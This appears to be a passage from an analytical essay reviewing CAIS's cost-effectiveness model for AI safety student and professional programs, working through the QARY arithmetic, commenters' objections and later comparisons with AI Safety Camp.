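CAIS's model leaves out the people whom participants displace. If a former student takes a job at a safety organisation that would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the field gains little. The model still counts the former student's research in full, because it adds up changes in only participants' careers. The problem is smaller for a professorship in general ML, where the other candidate might never have worked on safety.

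## What did commenters question, and what were they told?

Most of the discussion under *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* was about two hypothetical grants that CAIS used as baselines, since a funder who wants more safety research could skip field-building and pay researchers directly. One grant funds a research scientist for a year for $500,000, and the other funds a PhD student for five years for $250,000. Each grant moves the researcher from a topic of relevance 0 to trojans research, and the benefit ends when the funding does.

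### How one year of work becomes 84

CAIS estimates that the scientist's single year produces 84 QARYs and the student's five years produce 8.7. One commenter couldn't see how a year of work could be worth so many years, and wondered whether CAIS had counted indirect effects, such as the researcher going on to mentor others. It hadn't. A second commenter worked out most of the answer from the post: CAIS assumes that both researchers have 10 times the average ability, and it rates trojans research at 10 times the relevance of adversarial robustness. oliver z later confirmed this. Before any discounting, the scientist therefore produces

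$$1 \text{ year} \times 1 \times 10 \times 10 = 100 \text{ QARYs}$$

where the 1 is a scientist's scientist-equivalence.

In a reply, CAIS said the drop from 100 to 84 came from the time discount and productivity. At a discount of 20% a year, work spread evenly over the coming year is worth about 0.9 times as much as the same work done today, which brings 100 down to 90. The remaining drop to 84 is a further cut of about 6%. CAIS described productivity as only "very slightly" below its peak, so some of the 6% may come from the chance that the scientist leaves AI.

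For the PhD student, CAIS offered a rough sketch:

$$100 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 5 \times 0.5 = 12.5$$

The first 0.5 is productivity halfway through the degree, the 0.1 is a PhD student's scientist-equivalence, the 5 is the number of years, and the last 0.5 is the average time discount. CAIS added that correcting the errors in these rough numbers gives 8.4, but didn't list the corrections. (The published figure is 8.7. The difference is too small to matter and could be a typing slip.)

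The sketch is harder to reconcile with 8.7 than CAIS's reply suggests. At a 20% discount rate, work spread evenly over five years keeps about 60% of its value, not 50%, which raises the result to 15. Productivity grows during the degree, so the student's best work comes in the years that the model discounts most. But even if productivity rose in a straight line from zero to its peak over the five years, the student would still produce about 12 QARYs. Getting from 12 to 8.7 takes a further cut of about 30%. Research hours could explain it, because PhD students also take courses and teach, and so could the chance that the student leaves AI. The full model includes both factors, but the sketch omits them.

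One commenter was still puzzled that CAIS had compared one year of a scientist with five years of a student. In reply, oliver z mainly defended the tenfold gap between them. He thought this figure broadly fitted how selective scientist posts are and probably understated the gap in citations. He didn't say why CAIS chose those durations, though five years is about the length of an American PhD.

### Do student programs beat direct funding?

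In its summary, CAIS says that student groups and undergraduate stipends "compare favorably" with the baselines of directly funding a scientist or a PhD student. This is true of the stipends, at 340 QARYs per $1 million. The student group, at 140, is well above the PhD student but about 18% below the scientist. Later in the post, CAIS calls the two programs "competitive" with direct funding, which fits the numbers better.

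The comparison depends heavily on the tenfold ability. Participants in the student programs have average abilities between 0.9 and 1.5, and giving the baseline researchers an ability of 1 divides their results by 10:

| Baseline | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | The same at average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist, 1 year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | 17 |
| PhD student, 5 years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | 3.5 |

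If the directly funded scientist and PhD student are of average ability, all four student programs are more cost-effective than funding the PhD student. All except Atlas (4.7) also beat the scientist, though MLSS (19) does so only narrowly. CAIS's conclusion that Atlas and MLSS are less cost-effective than direct funding therefore relies mostly on funders being able to reliably select unusually productive researchers, which CAIS acknowledges.

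That seems more reasonable for the scientist than for the PhD student. A funder can read an established scientist's papers, but a student starting a PhD has far less of a record to judge.

The price matters too, because $500,000 is a lot to pay for an average scientist. Holton and Yagudin, who assessed a different training program in 2024, put the cost of funding an AI safety researcher through nonprofit grants at about $80,000 a year. If that paid for a year of an average scientist's work, the baseline would be about 105 QARYs per $1 million instead of 17. That would put direct funding much closer to the student group's 140, though 105 is probably too high because many people on such grants are more junior than an average scientist.

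CAIS assumes that the scientist who gets the grant would otherwise do nothing relevant to safety. It was less generous to its own trojan-detection competition, where it assumed that entrants other than engineers start at an average relevance of 5.05. If the scientist also started at 5.05, the gain in relevance would be 4.95 instead of 10, and the baseline would fall from 170 to about 83.

For the PhD baseline, however, the model counts nothing the student does after the degree, while for the student programs it counts whole careers. If a summer course can change a career, five years of funded research probably can too. Suppose the grant also leads the graduate to spend 10% of later research time on trojans instead of topics of relevance 0. Using CAIS's average scientist-equivalence of 0.67 for PhD graduates and its 20% discount, this adds nearly 10 QARYs before any adjustment for productivity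 or leaving AI, and more than doubles the grant's benefit.

### Questions with no visible reply

A later commenter looked for the tenfold ability in the published code and couldn't find it. Every ability variable in the parameter files was set to 1, and the average ability the commenter printed for each model was also 1. The commenter asked where the 10 came from, and no reply is visible.

The published figure of 84 includes the tenfold ability, since the arithmetic doesn't work without it. But the comment raises doubt about whether an outsider can reproduce the results from the files. CAIS says it used an ability of 1 for the professional programs, but it reports other averages for the student programs. If the code that produced the student results used 1 throughout, the correct figures would differ slightly from the published ones. The ranking wouldn't change, because the adjustments for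 Atlas and MLSS are only about 10%, and even the student group's PhD students are rated only 1.5.

Another commenter, writing some time after publication, liked the attempt to measure impact but found the later stages of the model hard to follow. They asked what the weights for different types of researcher were based on, how CAIS had arrived at the average abilities, and which of the critical inputs were CAIS's own views and which came from evidence the programs had gathered, such as feedback surveys. They also asked whether CAIS had changed its field-building programs because of the results and whether it still used the approach. These questions have no visible reply either.

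Some of these questions have partial answers elsewhere. Remarks by oliver z about selectivity and citations give a reason for valuing a scientist at 10 PhD students, but CAIS offers no such reason for valuing a professor at 10 scientists or an engineer at a tenth of one. CAIS also doesn't say what evidence supports the ability values of 1.1 for Atlas or 0.9 for MLSS. It had already disclosed that most inputs were quick second-hand guesses, but readers still can't tell which few had data behind them.

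The commenter also asked whether the model counts the benefit of someone moving from a useful topic to a more useful one, which it does. The commenter then suggested that Atlas sees a roughly ninefold increase at this stage because its participants would otherwise have done no useful AI work. This explanation is plausible, but CAIS didn't confirm it.

The question about CAIS's own programs is the most important one left open, because the model was mainly meant to help CAIS choose between programs. What happened to the four programs doesn't answer it. CAIS had already replaced MLSS when it published the results, so the published discussion can't have prompted the change, although earlier drafts of the model might have. Atlas, which CAIS didn't run, had also planned its cut in payments before then. CAIS announced no change to the undergraduate stipends. The student group wasn't a single program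 that anyone could expand or close, though real groups such as Georgia Tech's were still running in 2025–26.

### Where the practitioners' numbers came from

The companion post on professionals drew more detailed questions about method. One reader estimated that a quarter to a third of the sentences in the two posts were identical or nearly identical, and asked why CAIS hadn't published a single post. CAIS replied that it was doing the same analysis on different programs and wanted each post to stand alone. Questions about how CAIS made its estimates for one set of programs therefore tend to apply to the other.

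A LessWrong commenter noted that the results for the conference social and the workshop seemed to depend on how many people each event "converted" to safety research, and asked how CAIS estimated this. CAIS answered that it weighted its own relevance ratings by practitioners' estimates of how likely participants were to work on each topic before and after the event. It said it was very open to better methods contradicting its current figures.

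CAIS also argued that conversions had little effect on how the programs compared. Changes in relevance varied across the professional programs by a factor of only about 2 (excluding engineers who entered the competition), while cost per participant varied by a factor of about 20 and average scientist-equivalence by about 7.

The commenter wasn't persuaded, and still had no strong sense of why the practitioners held their beliefs. The commenter wrote that a model like this might help CAIS turn its intuitions into decisions, but was less clearly useful to anyone else. The chart that CAIS had cited changed all the programs' conversion rates together, so their relative positions stayed the same. If the workshop converted 100 times as many people as the social, the comparison would change. The commenter admitted not trying very hard to understand the spreadsheet and code.

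The objection seems right to me. A factor of 2 between programs is reassuring only if there is some reason to trust the estimates that produce it, and those estimates are in dispute.

CAIS could make the same argument about the student programs, and it would have the same weakness. Setting ability aside, the relevance stage multiplies Atlas's result by about 8 and MLSS's by about 4, which is again a difference of a factor of 2. Cost per participant differs by a factor of nearly 40 between Atlas and the stipends. But CAIS assumed much larger effects on students than on professionals. It expected its conference programs to raise the average relevance of participants' later research by about 0.05 to 0.1. For students, the relevance multipliers imply an average gain of very roughly 4 to 8 for each scientist-equivalent, partly because the programs also bring in people who wouldn't otherwise have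 become researchers.

The student estimates assume that a program influences an undergraduate at least 40 times as much as a conference event influences an established professor. The effect on undergraduates may well be far larger, but the published discussion contains no better evidence for a difference of that size.

### Half a research year from a conference social

Another commenter went through the code for the social and found that it raised the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.2574. An increase of 25% from a single social event seemed surprising. Most of it came from one line, which amounts to

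$$\frac{0.2 \times 3 + \frac{2}{10} \times 100}{400} \approx 0.05$$

The commenter guessed that the line meant 103 participants each gaining 0.2 QARYs, and asked if this was right. Another reading fits CAIS's description of its method better. The 3 and the 100 could be the relevance of two topics, and the 0.2 in front of each could be the expected number of attendees, out of 400, who move to that topic. On this reading, 97% of the social's benefit comes from roughly a one-in-five chance that a single attendee takes up a topic 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. An attendee could easily do so, but it's hard to see how anyone could tell whether the chance is one in five or one in fifty.

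The commenter then ran the model and found about 0.49 QARYs per attendee for the social, 0.6 for the workshop and 0.098 for the competition. The figure for the social follows from CAIS's inputs. The social's 310 or so attendees count as about 680 scientists, or 2.2 each, because a professor counts as 10. Multiplying 2.2 by the gain of 0.05 gives 0.11 QARYs a year. At a 20% discount, a long career that has already begun is worth a little over four present years, which brings the total to about 0.49.

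The number of attendees may also be wrong. The code divides the total gain by 400 people, but the attendance distribution elsewhere in the code averages about 312. Using 312 in both places would raise the social's gain per attendee by 28%. The commenter acknowledged that CAIS might know of a particularly valuable collaboration that began at the event. No reply is visible.

By comparison, the reconstructed figure for MLSS is about 0.12 QARYs per student. In the model, one person's attendance at a social is therefore worth about four times as much as one student's place on a nine-week course. Some of that gap makes sense because people at a major ML conference are already researchers and can change topic at once. Much of the rest comes from the weight of 10 for professors and from judgements about highly relevant topics. Anyone who finds half a research year per attendee unbelievable has reason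 to doubt the student estimates too, because they use the same weight for professors.

### Later uses of the model

In January 2024 Arb Research, a research consultancy, published an assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor. The camp's organisers paid $10,000 for the assessment, and Arb's directors were former participants. Unlike CAIS, Arb started from what participants had gone on to do. Of 101 people from three past camps, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after attending, not counting their camp projects. Eight of those 21 had no earlier research experience in related fields and had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

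From this, Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. The estimate has no control group, and some of the 8 might have entered the field anyway. But someone had checked those 8 people's careers, and CAIS could offer no comparable evidence for its pipeline probabilities.

In the comments at Arb Research, aogara linked to CAIS's model and asked how the camp compared. Sam Holton did a quick conversion, assuming that each new researcher costs $30,000 and produces 10 QARYs, and got 333 QARYs per $1 million for the camp. He thought this was similar to CAIS's estimates for MLSS, but the final estimate for MLSS is 19. He may have been looking at one of the results from the first two stages, 190 and 270, which don't include the adjustments for topics and timing. The final estimate closest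 to 333 is 340, for undergraduate stipends.

Joel Becker replied that 333 was much too optimistic. CAIS counts an engineer as only a tenth of a scientist, and at a 20% discount even an endless career adds up to only about 5 present years, so 10 was impossible. Holton then assumed that half of the new researchers become scientists, ignored the engineers, and reduced 10 years of work to 4.5:

$$333 \times 0.45 \times 0.5 \approx 75$$

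He added that the true figure would be even lower because new researchers take time to enter the field, and that a three-year delay would roughly halve it. That gives about 38, twice MLSS's result.

Even 38 isn't really comparable with 19, because Holton's conversion implicitly gives every new researcher an ability of 1 and a topic relevance of 1, while CAIS's estimate for MLSS includes work on topics that CAIS rates much higher. If the camp's new researchers worked on topics with an average relevance of 4, and would otherwise have done no relevant work, the 38 would become about 150, slightly above the student group. The exchange still shows how much the discount rate and the researcher weights can lower an optimistic estimate, which in this case fell by a factor of more than 4 within a day.

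Ryan Kidd of MATS had a broader objection to such comparisons. Some researchers attend AI Safety Camp and later MATS, so it's hard to say which program produced them. He recommended judging each program by how well it does its part, and giving more money to whichever stage most limits the supply of researchers. Holton agreed that programs at different stages complement each other, so a simple comparison of cost per researcher can mislead. Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, rejected the idea of a pipeline altogether, saying that people's paths into the field aren't that linear. Both criticisms also apply to CAIS's student model.

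The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports student groups among other projects, also linked to CAIS's student post in April 2024, when it advertised for a co-founder to spin off its support for AI safety groups. CAIS's estimate is favourable to such groups, but the link alone doesn't show that the estimate influenced the decision to create the spin-off.
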